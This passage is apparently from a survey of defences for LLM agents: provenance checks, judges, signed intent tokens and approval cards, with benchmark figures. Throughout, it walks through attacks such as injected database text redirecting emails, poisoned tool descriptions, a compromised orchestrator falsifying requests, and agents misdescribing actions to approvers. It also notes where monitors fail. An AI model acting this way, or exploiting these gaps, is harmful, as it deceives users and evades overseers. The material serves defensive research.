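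On Agent-Sentry Bench, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. The other layers mainly save time. When the classifier came first, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, so the average delay was 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge reviewed every action. In the shopping agent, however, 15% of decisions reached the judge. With a less carefully written prompt, the judge alone allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks, so relying on it for every decision would be risky.

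On the original tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 5.5 for Agent-Sentry with hand-written tests. Progent restricts tools and argument values with written rules, such as a list of permitted email addresses. In some tasks, a user wanted to email a colleague called Lily, while in others an attacker tried to send Lily an email that the user hadn't requested. The list has to either include her and allow the attack or exclude her and block the legitimate email. Agent-Sentry traced the address in the attack to an untrusted source, and the judge found that the user hadn't asked to email anyone.

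### Sending money when asked to request it

An agent can misread a request even if all its information comes from the user. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends him $30 instead. Both the name and the amount come directly from the user, so a check on their origin would approve the payment.

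Their system, ProvenanceGuard, looks for evidence to support the whole action. It checks three things before a call can run:

1. The tool must suit the subtask it is meant to carry out. A tool that sends money doesn't suit a subtask of requesting it.
2. The arguments must follow from the request or from earlier results. If the user said $30, an amount of $300 fails. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
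3. The context must not support a different action equally well. If a user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask.

For the last check, let $(t,a)$ be the proposed tool and its arguments. The action passes only if

$$\neg \exists (t',a') \not\equiv (t,a) : \text{Admissible}(t',a')$$

where "admissible" means that the other action would also have a suitable tool and supported arguments. A model looks for such alternatives without seeing the agent's proposal, so it can't simply defend what the agent chose.

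In the mathematical framework, the subtask must also help fulfil the user's request, which rules out sending Daniel money. But the implementation takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and only asks the model whether the tool suits it. The check should catch the mistake if the agent planned to request the money and picked the wrong tool, but the payment may pass if the agent planned to send the money, because the tool then suits the plan. She and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong plan can make a wrong action look justified.

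They compared the system with a plain judge, which received definitions of the three kinds of error and decided in a single answer whether an action was wrong. They also tried a single prompt that asked for evidence on all three points. The figures below are averages over 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B.

| Method | Wrong runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Wrong runs missed, WorkBench | Correct runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | Successful runs stopped, WorkBench |
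|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 44.3% | 32.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| Single prompt asking for evidence | 14.7% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 36.8% |
| ProvenanceGuard | 2.1% | 18.7% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

Asking the judge for evidence produced much of the improvement in catching errors. Splitting the work into stages then greatly reduced unnecessary stops on WorkBench, a set of office tasks. The Agent-SafetyBench cases mostly involve requests with missing information, which suits ProvenanceGuard's search for other interpretations. On WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard missed more errors than the plain judge, both with GPT-5 (7.4% versus 2.3%) and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% versus 13.1%).

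The false-positive rate on Agent-SafetyBench comes from only 34 correct runs, so the gap between ProvenanceGuard and the plain judge is about one run. The successful WorkBench runs may include some where the agent correctly guessed what a vague request meant, so stopping them may not always have been a mistake. Neither benchmark included the agents' plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them from the context and the proposed actions. This may have made the plans fit the actions better than real ones would.

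ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the plain judge. It took 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 7.5 seconds with the locally run Qwen model. She and colleagues did not measure attack success or how many tasks agents completed with the system in place, and their tests included no attackers.

### A 1% error rate over 50 actions

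A false-positive rate that sounds low for one action can be high for a long task. If a check wrongly stops each legitimate action with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the probability that it interrupts a task of $n$ actions at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $n = 50$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$, so the check would interrupt about 39% of tasks that contain nothing wrong.

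| False positives per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

In Claude Code's auto mode, which people use every day, a model decides whether the agent may act without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the mode as a way to help users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* explains that a quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever it flags. gu-log (2026) reports that on 10,000 real tool calls, the filter had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, which the slower check reduced to 0.4%.

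Reducing false positives left some harmful actions undetected. According to BestHub, the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, so manual approval did not amount to careful review of every action.

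Agent-Sentry's rates apply to whole runs, which contain about two reviewed actions on average. Its 3.6% false-positive rate on Agent-Sentry Bench is therefore roughly 1.8% per action. At that rate, it would interrupt about 60% of tasks with 50 reviewed actions. To interrupt no more than 5% of such tasks, a check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per action.

Real errors are probably not independent. If something about a particular supplier triggers a check, the check may stop every payment to that supplier without affecting other tasks. False alarms would then interrupt fewer tasks, but would interrupt each of those several times. The expected number of false alarms stays the same, at one for every 100 legitimate actions when $f$ is 1%.

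Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. If one action in 10,000 is malicious, even a check that catches every attack will raise about 100 false alarms per attack if its false-positive rate is 1%.

A check could avoid some interruptions by offering a safer action instead of just blocking the proposed one. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains an instruction to pay account C, which the agent proposes to do. Blocking the payment stops the attack but leaves the bill unpaid. PROVISO can choose to pay B instead, still taking the amount from the invoice. It learns from past outcomes how to weigh the source of the information and how well each action would serve the user.

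This requires a second possible action. In the prompt-injection test, Yan and colleagues ran both options in a copy of the environment before choosing one. Copying a benchmark environment is much easier than copying a real system such as a company's bank account. In their other three main tests, the only alternative was to refuse, so PROVISO could only allow or block the action. It still scored 7.07 points above the best competing system in a test of individual tool calls, measured by F1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

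### What reaches the judge, and from whom

Agent-Sentry's judge receives only part of the evidence. Because the software cuts each argument to 120 characters, the judge might see the opening of the sales email but not a list of customers further down. When a value comes from an untrusted file, the judge gets only a small window of text around it. The small window keeps most of an attacker's text away from the judge, but may leave out a sentence that explains why the agent chose that value.

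An attacker may have written the excerpts that the judge does read. Sequeira and Iqbal limit their judge's role for this reason, citing earlier studies in which people manipulated model judges. The system blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks across three standard ways of phrasing an injection. These phrasings targeted the agent, and a message written to persuade the judge that a payment was legitimate would be a harder test.

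The record of sources can also be wrong. In Agent-Sentry, the model that runs the agent reports where it got each argument, and planted text may lead it to name the wrong source. The software partly compensates by searching for the value in the named source and in the untrusted material the agent has read. This works quite well for an account number copied exactly, but not for a summary or a figure the agent calculated.

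An intruder in the orchestrator's code could falsify both the reported source and the stored text used to verify it. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that the software around the agent is trustworthy, and Fan and colleagues include the software that tracks provenance among the parts PACT must trust. ProvenanceGuard similarly relies on the agent's plan and history.

### The three altered sales requests

Provenance is good evidence when text planted in the sales database makes the agent change the email's recipient to an outside address. PACT would block the address because the recipient is a target and the database comment is untrusted. Agent-Sentry would probably block the call or send it to the judge. The leadership team's real addresses also come from a tool, so for PACT to allow them, someone would first have to configure it to trust the staff directory as a source of recipients. An email to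 the wrong colleague is harder to catch, since that address also comes from the directory and may already be on the list of known recipients.

An added export of the customer table may contain no suspicious argument. PACT explicitly excludes cases where an agent chooses a harmful tool but fills in its arguments from trusted values. Agent-Sentry could detect that an export has never followed a sales query, but it might allow the export if the two often occur together. In the version with hand-written tests, a call also goes ahead if no rule applies to it. ProvenanceGuard's first stage would check whether the export suited the agent's plan, so the export could pass if the agent had added it to the plan.

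If the orchestrator falsifies the user's request to include an outside partner's address, the address appears to come from the user. PACT then gives it the user's trust level, which is higher than an ordinary tool's. One of Agent-Sentry's hand-written tests treats a sensitive value that appears word for word in the user's prompt as a sign that the call is legitimate, and the judge reads the same false prompt. ProvenanceGuard finds evidence for the recipient in the request and nothing that favors another recipient.

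## Signed records of intent

A falsified request gets past a provenance check because the software has no evidence of who wrote it. A digital signature could supply that evidence. The signer has a private key $sk$, which only the signer should hold, and a mathematically linked public key $pk$, which anyone may have. Software computes a signature, $\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$, from the private key and a message $m$. Anyone with the public key can then run $\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which fails if the message has changed at all or if a different key produced the signature.

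An orchestrator could ignore a signed request but couldn't alter it without detection. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 add records of intent, most of them signed, to the systems companies already use to control access. The proposals differ mainly in what the record contains and who can get one issued.

### What an OAuth token leaves out

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for a person to let an application use an online service without giving it their password. The person approves a set of permissions called scopes, such as reading a calendar or sending email. An authorisation server then issues an access token, which the application attaches to every request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them, so someone who copies one can use it until it expires.

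In the sales example, the employee may have given the assistant permission to send email months before asking for the report. The mail server gets the same kind of token whether the email is going to the leadership team or to a competitor. The token shows that the assistant is allowed to send email for this employee, but not why it is sending this one.

Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, argues that OAuth relies on applications running fixed code. When a developer has written every step in advance, a user who approves the application has in effect approved those steps. A language model chooses its steps as it goes, so the same approval covers actions nobody foresaw. Several agents in one program may also share a token, so the service can't tell which one is calling.

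Delegation adds to the problem. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that OAuth was not designed to efficiently handle agents delegating to other agents. According to *HDP* (2026), an agent at the end of a chain has no standard way to verify whether a person authorised its instruction, and within what limits. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange can record that one agent acts for another, which acts for a user, but Goswami points out that it leaves enforcement to implementers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed that users issue signed credentials that identify the agent and state what it may do and in what context.

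### Agentic JWT's fingerprint of an agent

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a common format for signed tokens, made up of named fields and a signature. Agentic JWT adds fields that describe the agent and its job. Goswami published the design in September 2025 and revised its specification, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), in June 2026. In both versions, the authorisation server signs the token.

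The agent's identity is a checksum, a hash of the settings that shape its behaviour. In simplified form,

$$c = \text{SHA256}(\text{name},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{tools},\ \text{configuration})$$

where the configuration includes the choice of model. The company registers this value before it puts the agent to use. Whenever the agent needs to call a service, a small library inside the agent's process recomputes the checksum, and the authorisation server compares it with the registered one. If someone has edited the system prompt or added a tool, the values differ and the server refuses to issue a token.

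By default, the checksum covers each tool's name, description and parameters but not its code. Someone could rewrite the email tool to send a copy of every message to an outsider without changing the checksum. A stricter setting includes the code, but the company then has to register the agent again whenever the code changes.

The checksum also covers only the prompt template, which the application fills in with the user's words or the results of earlier calls. Goswami acknowledges that these additions are hard to distinguish from prompt injection, and that the system's handling of them still needs testing in a range of real situations. Text planted in the sales database would reach the model as a tool result, so an agent that obeyed it could still have the correct checksum.

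### Workflow steps and the delegation chain

Other fields in the token describe the job. A company can register a workflow, which lists the steps in order, the agent allowed to run each one, and any approvals required. For the sales report, the steps might be a database query, a directory lookup and an email. An agent gets and uses a token as follows.

1. The library sends the server the agent's name and checksum, the workflow and current step, the scopes it needs, and lists of the parent agents and completed steps.
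2. The server verifies the checksum.
3. It then verifies that this agent may run this step and that the required earlier steps appear on the list.
4. The server signs a token, which normally lasts five minutes.
5. The agent signs its request to the service with its own private key. The service verifies that signature using the agent's public key, which is in the token.

The last step is called proof of possession. It removes the main weakness of a bearer token, because a thief who copies the token can't use it without the agent's private key.

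To record the delegation chain, the server joins the agents' names in order, hashes the result and keeps the first 16 characters:

$$d = \text{first}_{16}\big(\text{SHA256}(\text{"orchestrator|email-agent"})\big)$$

It records the completed steps the same way. A service that knows the expected order can compute the same values to detect a missing or unexpected agent. However, the hash doesn't prove that the orchestrator delegated the job, because the names come from the library's request. Goswami recommends, but doesn't require, that the server verify that each parent agent authorised the delegation.

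The list of completed steps has the same weakness. If a step needs approval, the server looks for the approval in the list sent with the request, so an intruder who controlled the library could add it. The request also determines whether the server enforces the workflow, and by default the server does not. A service that relied on workflows would have to reject tokens that don't contain a workflow.

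The workflow is also a rather indirect record of what the user wants. The company registers it before the user types anything, so it describes a kind of job, not the user's specific request. The token in the 2025 paper had a field for context, such as the code repository and branch the agent was working on. The 2026 specification doesn't list that field, and none of its listed fields holds the arguments of a call.

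In Goswami's example, an agent with few privileges tricks a more privileged one into modifying critical system files. Agentic JWT would stop the first agent from using the second one's token, and would stop the second from acting outside its assigned step. But if the privileged agent is at that step and has permission to write files, it can present a valid token while changing the wrong file.

### Twelve threats and an unpublished result

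Goswami tested the design on a system of four agents that finds and patches vulnerable software packages. The paper lists 12 threats, including stolen tokens, skipped approvals and prompt injection. Goswami reproduced them with ordinary OAuth tokens, then repeated the scenarios with Agentic JWT. Goswami reports that the prototype blocked all threat requests but defers the full results to a later journal article.

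The paper doesn't report how many requests that was or how many legitimate requests the system blocked, so the 100% is hard to interpret. Goswami had also matched every threat to a defence in advance, and the list of threats has no separate case for a wrong argument in a call that the workflow allows. The paper puts the added delay at under one millisecond in one place and under two in another. The 2026 specification gives an overhead of about 4.3% compared with issuing an ordinary OAuth token.

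One threat is that an attacker replaces the library with a malicious version. As a defence, the library reports its own checksum, which the server compares with the checksums of official releases. But the server also shares those official checksums with other services, so a malicious library could probably report a correct one. Goswami offers enclave attestation as an option, which would be stronger because the hardware would measure the library.

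### The life of an intent certificate

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that creates a new record, called an intent certificate, for each request. The gateway keeps the certificate and sends back an identifier to use in later calls, along with a few details such as the allowed kinds of action and the expiry time. The certificate has no signature. The gateway doesn't need one to recognise its own record, but nobody else can verify the certificate independently.

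Suppose a user asks for a summary of this period's records.

1. **Creation.** The gateway takes the user's authenticated message and ignores attachments, web pages and tool results as sources of authority. Rules or a model sort the request into classes, here "read" and "summarise", and set limits on which records the agent may use and what it may do with them. The certificate also holds a hash of the request, a confidence score and an expiry time.
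2. **Narrowing.** When the agent asks which tools it has, the gateway starts with those that the company's fixed policy allows and removes any the certificate doesn't cover. The agent never sees the export tool.
3. **Consistency test.** When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, its arguments and its likely effect with the certificate.
4. **Routing.** The gateway refuses the call, asks for clarification, saves a draft, calculates the call's impact before going further, requests confirmation or executes the call.
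5. **Expiry.** The certificate lapses after a set time, after a set number of turns in the conversation, or once the action is complete. The sample certificate lasts five minutes. The prototype uses only the time limit.

For a certificate $C$, a tool $t$, arguments $x$ and predicted effect $\hat e$, the consistency test is

$$\text{Class}(t) \subseteq I_C^+ \;\land\; \text{Class}(t) \cap I_C^- = \emptyset \;\land\; B_R^C(x) = 1 \;\land\; B_E^C(\hat e) = 1$$

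Here $I_C^+$ and $I_C^-$ are the allowed and forbidden classes, $B_R^C$ tests whether the arguments stay within the permitted records, and $B_E^C$ tests whether the effect stays within its limits. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent proposes 2350, the action's class is allowed, but the amount fails the check.

The algorithm for handling a call applies the company's fixed policy first. It then validates the certificate, estimates the effect and runs the consistency test. If the certificate and the gateway call for different levels of review, the stricter one applies. A certificate can therefore remove permissions but never add them:

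$$\text{Visible}_{\text{intent}} \subseteq \text{Visible}_{\text{static}}$$

This is an advantage over AARM, which lets a user's request turn a refusal into permission. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a falsified request can't authorise an export that the company forbids, although it can still authorise anything the fixed policy allows.

A request with several parts needs more than one certificate. If a user says "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve," the first certificate covers only finding and showing the records. Once the user approves one, the gateway issues a second certificate for deleting it.

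### Forty unsafe drafts

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials in which language models wrote the certificates and chose the calls. They ran each of 34 invented tasks three times on each of three open-weight models. The task involved an attack or an ambiguous request in 198 trials and was legitimate in the other 108.

The system executed no unsafe actions, but completed none of the legitimate tasks without review. Of the 108 trials of legitimate tasks, 36 ended with a draft waiting for approval and 67 failed because the agent's call was malformed. A gateway that never executed anything would also have a perfect safety score. The study didn't run the same models without certificates. In a separate scripted test, the gateway executed no unsafe actions even without certificates.

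The gateway accepted unsafe drafts in 40 of the 198 attack or ambiguous trials (20.2%). In 24 of them, the amount was larger than the user had asked for and the certificate's limits were missing or too loose. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description had led the agent to disguise a harmful action as creating a record. A careful reviewer could still reject these drafts, but the study didn't include any reviewers.

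In a separate test of 55 requests per model, the models chose the right class of request 73% to 85% of the time but identified the right records only 18% to 58% of the time. A certificate for the sales email would need exact recipients, and these results suggest that a model shouldn't be the only source for them.

Zhu and Wang also applied stricter rules to the recorded trials. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but legitimate drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. They wrote the rules after examining the failures and made no new runs, so the rules may do less well on new tasks.

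### A scope that can only shrink

*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) proposes a signed token that identifies the principal, the person or organisation whose intent it records. The token also states a class of action, a scope and, optionally, bounds on the action's arguments. The sample token allows an agent to trade US shares during set hours, with no order above $5 million.

Software called a gate must validate the token before the action runs. It verifies the signature and expiry time, compares the action and its parameters with the declaration, and rejects a token identifier that it has already seen. If any check fails, the gate cancels the action, and the agent can't try again until the principal authorises a new token. By default, permission lasts 512 seconds. Williams reports that validation took two to three milliseconds in one implementation, or less than one with caching. These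 figures don't measure how many attacks the gate stops.

An agent that delegates work must issue a further token with a narrower scope than its own. If $S_0$ is the scope in the first token and $S_n$ the scope of the last sub-agent, then

$$S_0 \supsetneq S_1 \supsetneq \dots \supsetneq S_n$$

If the user authorises the orchestrator to query sales and email the leadership team, the orchestrator may authorise the email agent to email only that team. Each agent's token includes the identifier of the token above it, so the gate can trace the permission back. Read literally, the rule also prevents an agent from handing its whole job to an equally capable replacement. Other passages in the draft require only that the new scope stay within the old one, which is probably what most systems need.

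The rule protects well against a sub-agent that tries to exceed its authority, but less well against an intruder who has compromised the orchestrator and can issue tokens for anything within its scope. The limits in the first token therefore matter most, but the bounds that would make them precise are optional. *AIP* (2026) describes another delegation design, which uses a simple signed token for a single call and a chained token for jobs that pass through several agents.

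Goswami's specification and Williams's proposal are both Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Internet-Drafts are proposals, not standards. They expire within six months, and their authors can replace or abandon them at any time. The IETF's page for the first version of *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) lists it as an individual submission and shows no sign that the IETF had taken it up. Both Goswami and Williams have applied for patents on their designs, which could discourage other companies from adopting the designs.

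### A token for the sales email

The table below applies Williams's format to the email in the sales request. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | What the gate can check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's approval service | Which public key to use |
| Subject | The email agent | Which agent the token is for |
| Audience | The gate in front of the mail server | That the token is meant for this gate |
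| Principal | The sales employee | Whose authority the action uses |
| Action class | Send email | That the call isn't a query or an export |
| Scope | Q3 sales report | That the email belongs to this job |
| Bounds | The leadership team's addresses; one message | The recipients and the number of emails |
| Parent token | Identifier of the orchestrator's token | That the orchestrator could grant this permission |
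| Issue and expiry times | 512 seconds apart | That the permission is still current |
| Token identifier | A unique value | That nobody has used this token before |
| Signature | Computed over all the other fields | That nobody has changed them |

Software can easily compare an address with a list, but the label "Q3 sales report" isn't enough for the gate to check whether an attachment contains anything else. The subject field names the email agent, but Williams's required fields don't include a public key for that agent, so the gate needs another way to confirm that the agent is presenting the token. Agentic JWT's proof of possession would provide one.

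The user typed "the leadership team", so the approval service has to look up the addresses. It should get them directly from the staff directory, not through the orchestrator, as with SIEVE's directory lookup.

With this token, the gate blocks a changed recipient because the new address is outside the bounds. If the token had only the mandatory action class and scope, an email to an outsider would still count as sending email and could pass. Agentic JWT has no field for the recipient, so its token would be valid for any email sent at the right step. Zhu and Wang's gateway would catch the change only if the certificate included the right addresses.

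If the orchestrator adds an export of the customer table, that step needs its own token. The orchestrator can't issue a valid one if its own token covers only sales figures and email. Agentic JWT would refuse a token for an unregistered export step. But if the scope for the sales query allowed the agent to read the whole database, it could use that query's token to read the customer table too. An intent certificate for a summary and an email would leave out the "export" class, so the gateway would hide a separate export tool and refuse any call to it.

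If the orchestrator changes the request after the approval service has signed the token, the gate blocks the altered email because it no longer fits the signed declaration. But if the change comes before signing, the approval service signs the false version, which includes the outside partner's address within its bounds. Every check in the table then succeeds, and the email goes out.

### What a valid signature establishes

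A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed this exact text. If investigators later find that the report went to the wrong person, they can establish which declaration permitted it and whose key signed that declaration, even if the declaration was false.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the declaration matches what the user asked for. An orchestrator might draft "send the report to the leadership team and our partner", and the user's application might sign the draft without displaying it. The signature would be genuine even though the user never asked to send the report to the partner.

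A signature also can't settle what a broad declaration covers. Suppose the employee signs a token for "quarterly reporting". Exporting the customer table may or may not be part of that job. Someone can list the permitted tables in advance, or a model can decide when the call arrives. The model can make the same mistakes about a signed declaration as about an unsigned one.

The gate detects and blocks only deviations that the principal's signed declaration rules out. An injected instruction to send a misleading report to the leadership team would stay within the scope of the sales token. Williams writes more broadly that the gate detects and blocks any deviation, because the principal has declared and signed the action beforehand. In the same draft, Williams describes protection against prompt injection more carefully, as blocking out-of-scope actions.

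### Who can get a declaration signed

The protection against a changed request depends on who holds the signing key and on what that party knows when it signs.

| Who signs | What an intruder in the orchestrator can do |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator | Sign any false request |
| A server that relies on the orchestrator's report | Get a genuine signature on a false request, within the server's rules |
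| The user's application, running separately, which signs what the user typed | Ignore or delay the request, but not alter it undetected |

A signature from the orchestrator protects a request only after it has left the orchestrator. It could stop a relay from changing the request on its way to a sub-agent, but it doesn't protect against an intruder in the orchestrator, who can sign as easily as the legitimate software.

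Agentic JWT keeps the main signing key on the authorisation server, where an intruder in the orchestrator can't reach it, but the intruder may not need the key. The server decides what to sign from the checksum, workflow step and delegation chain reported by a library that runs inside the agent's process. An intruder who controls that process can report the expected values and receive a genuine token. Proof of possession doesn't help either, because the agent's private key is in the same process. The intruder still can't exceed the scopes the server grants, which limits the damage if the company has kept them narrow.

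Williams is less clear about who holds the signing key. The draft says the principal signs the declaration, but its sample token lists a service as the issuer and identifies the principal only in another field. If the service signs on the principal's behalf, the signature proves that the service accepted the declaration, but a company would still have to establish how the service learned what the principal wanted.

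The same question applies to Zhu and Wang's gateway, which uses no signature. The gateway creates a certificate when a client sends it the text of a request, and Zhu and Wang assume that this text comes from an authenticated user message. As with AARM, that assumption is safe only if the user's application sends the text directly, not through the orchestrator.

Having the user's application sign the request is therefore the strongest arrangement in the table, but only if the application is truly separate from the orchestrator. In many products, the chat window's server and the orchestrator are parts of one program, and an intruder in one may be able to read the other's keys. Moving the key to a separate signing service prevents the intruder from copying it, but the service must also reject text that the orchestrator supplies, or the intruder can still use the key. A person could instead sign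 with a key on their own phone or computer, which would keep the key off the company's servers, but the device must show them exactly what they are signing.

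## Tying a person's approval to the action that runs

When an agent system asks a person to approve an action, the agent often writes the question. Suppose an intruder in the orchestrator adds an outside address to the sales email and asks, "Send the Q3 report to the leadership team?" The user says yes, and the outsider gets the report too. AARM's "step up" decision, which pauses an action until a person approves it, doesn't help if the person reads only the orchestrator's wording.

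Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested almost this case, with 15 language models as approvers. A user asks an agent to email a report to the boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but all refused when they read a card that separate software had built from the pending call. The test included no people, but a person who isn't shown the extra recipient can't object to it either.

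The orchestrator could also describe the email honestly, get approval, and then change the recipient. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight agent frameworks for this. Three ran exactly the action the person had approved. A fourth did so unless someone could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, another party could change the action after approval. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) sorts such mismatches by cause and finds that comparing a call's recorded fields misses cases where the same call has a wider effect than the person approved.

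Banks had to solve a similar problem. European payment rules require the code that authorises a remote payment to be linked to the amount and payee the customer sees, so changing either invalidates the code.

### A card built from the pending action

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents that operate a web browser. In one of their tests, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers money. The Verifiable Action Card does not use the label, unlike an ordinary confirmation prompt, which copies it and so leads the user to think they are approving a draft.

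1. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted software reads the form's real contents, including the destination site, recipient, amount and any file.
2. The software compares these with the user's typed instruction. It marks the action as elevated risk if the instruction doesn't mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked for information.
3. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it. The most prominent button is "Deny".
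4. If the user approves, the software compares the approved details with the outgoing request as the browser sends it. A mismatch cancels the action and brings the card back.

The paper is inconsistent about the last comparison. One passage lists only the recipient and amount, while another adds the type of action and its destination. The longer list is safer because a page could keep the recipient and amount but send the form to a different site.

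Irshad and colleagues ran 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, though some models got only a subset. Across five models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time without confirmation, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The agents completed 80%, 77% and 78% of legitimate tasks under those same three conditions.

A script played the user in these tests. With the card, it denied every action marked as elevated risk, so the 0% shows that the software flagged the attacks but doesn't show whether people would heed the warning. With the ordinary prompt, the script refused only if the description named an alarming operation the user hadn't asked for. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap to what the user sees, but the script also followed different rules for the two prompts.

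For the sales email, the card would flag an outside address that the user never mentioned. If the email were addressed to the wrong colleague, the card would show the address without a warning, because the rule covers only outside recipients. The design also assumes that nobody has modified the agent's code or the typed instruction. A separate gateway would have to build the card and make the final comparison to protect against an intruder in the orchestrator.

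### When the software can't read the action

An email has a recipient field that software can copy onto a card, but a command that starts a program may reveal very little about what the program will do. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, considers this harder case and defines a property called consent integrity. Let $A$ be an action and $R(A)$ the description the person reads. Consent integrity has four conditions:

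- Trusted software computes $R(A)$ from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- $R(A)$ includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys anything permanently.
- The agent can't alter the display or answer the question itself.
- No other action $A' \neq A$ can run on the consent given for $R(A)$.

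No analyser can fully meet the second condition, since some compiled programs are too opaque to read. Weng therefore asks only that the analyser report every relevant fact it can reliably extract and mark anything it can't classify as "uninspectable" or high risk. The person may then have to decide with little information, but the software won't have labelled an unreadable action as safe.

Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary system tools. It flagged 90.0% of them and missed 10.0%, all of which used tools on its trusted list. It also asked for approval on 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal commands and marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. Expanding the list would reduce approval prompts but let more abuse through.

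The prototype asked for approval more often for normal commands than for abusive ones, so a user can infer almost nothing about danger from being asked. Warnings that named a specific danger were more informative, appearing for about 30% of the abusive commands (405 of 1,330) and about 9% of the normal ones.

The prototype includes the analyser and ties each approval to a hash of the exact action. Weng assumes, but did not build, a display the agent can't alter and a barrier that stops it from bypassing approval.

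### Signing both the action and the text

*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) proposes a token that a person's phone signs after displaying an action. The signing key stays in the phone's secure hardware, and the service that carries out the action accepts only keys registered beforehand. OASNT is an Internet-Draft from July 2026 that expires in January 2027, and it reports no tests.

The token contains two digests (another word for hashes). One covers the action, and the other covers the text on the screen. If the leadership team consists of Ana and Ben, the action might become this string:

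```
email.send|attachment=q3-sales.pdf&to=ana@corp.example,ben@corp.example
```

The phone would display this text:

```
email.send
attachment: q3-sales.pdf
to: ana@corp.example,ben@corp.example
```

Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the first string for an action $x$, $\mathcal{D}(x)$ the second, and $H$ the hash function. The token's two digests are

$$\text{adg} = H(\mathcal{A}(x)), \qquad \text{dsp} = H(\mathcal{D}(x))$$

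Before sending the email, the mail service's gate computes both digests from the action it is about to run and compares them with the signed ones. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and a single-use number. It marks the number as used only after every other check passes. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a damaged copy of the token, use up the number and block the real email.

In the table, $x$ is the email the user wanted, $y$ is the same email with an outside address, and $z$ is an export of the customer table.

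| What the orchestrator does | Digests in the token | Digests the gate computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the right email | $H(\mathcal{A}(x)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | $H(\mathcal{A}(x)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | The email goes out |
| Sends the same email again | $H(\mathcal{A}(x)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | $H(\mathcal{A}(x)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | The gate refuses the used number |
| Changes the recipient after approval | $H(\mathcal{A}(x)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | $H(\mathcal{A}(y)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(y))$ | The gate refuses |
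| Changes the recipient before approval and gives the phone false text | $H(\mathcal{A}(y)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | $H(\mathcal{A}(y)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(y))$ | The gate refuses because the text differs |
| Adds an export and reuses the email's token | $H(\mathcal{A}(x)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(x))$ | $H(\mathcal{A}(z)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(z))$ | The gate refuses |
| Falsifies the request, and the phone displays the outside address | $H(\mathcal{A}(y)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(y))$ | $H(\mathcal{A}(y)),\ H(\mathcal{D}(y))$ | The email goes out if the person approves |

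The fourth row shows why the second digest is needed. If the phone signed only the action, the gate would find a match even though the person had read about a different email.

In the last row, every digest matches, so only the user can stop the email. The user remembers asking for the report to go to the leadership team, and an intruder can't edit that memory. The earlier checks didn't have this advantage, and neither would a manager who approves requests for other people.

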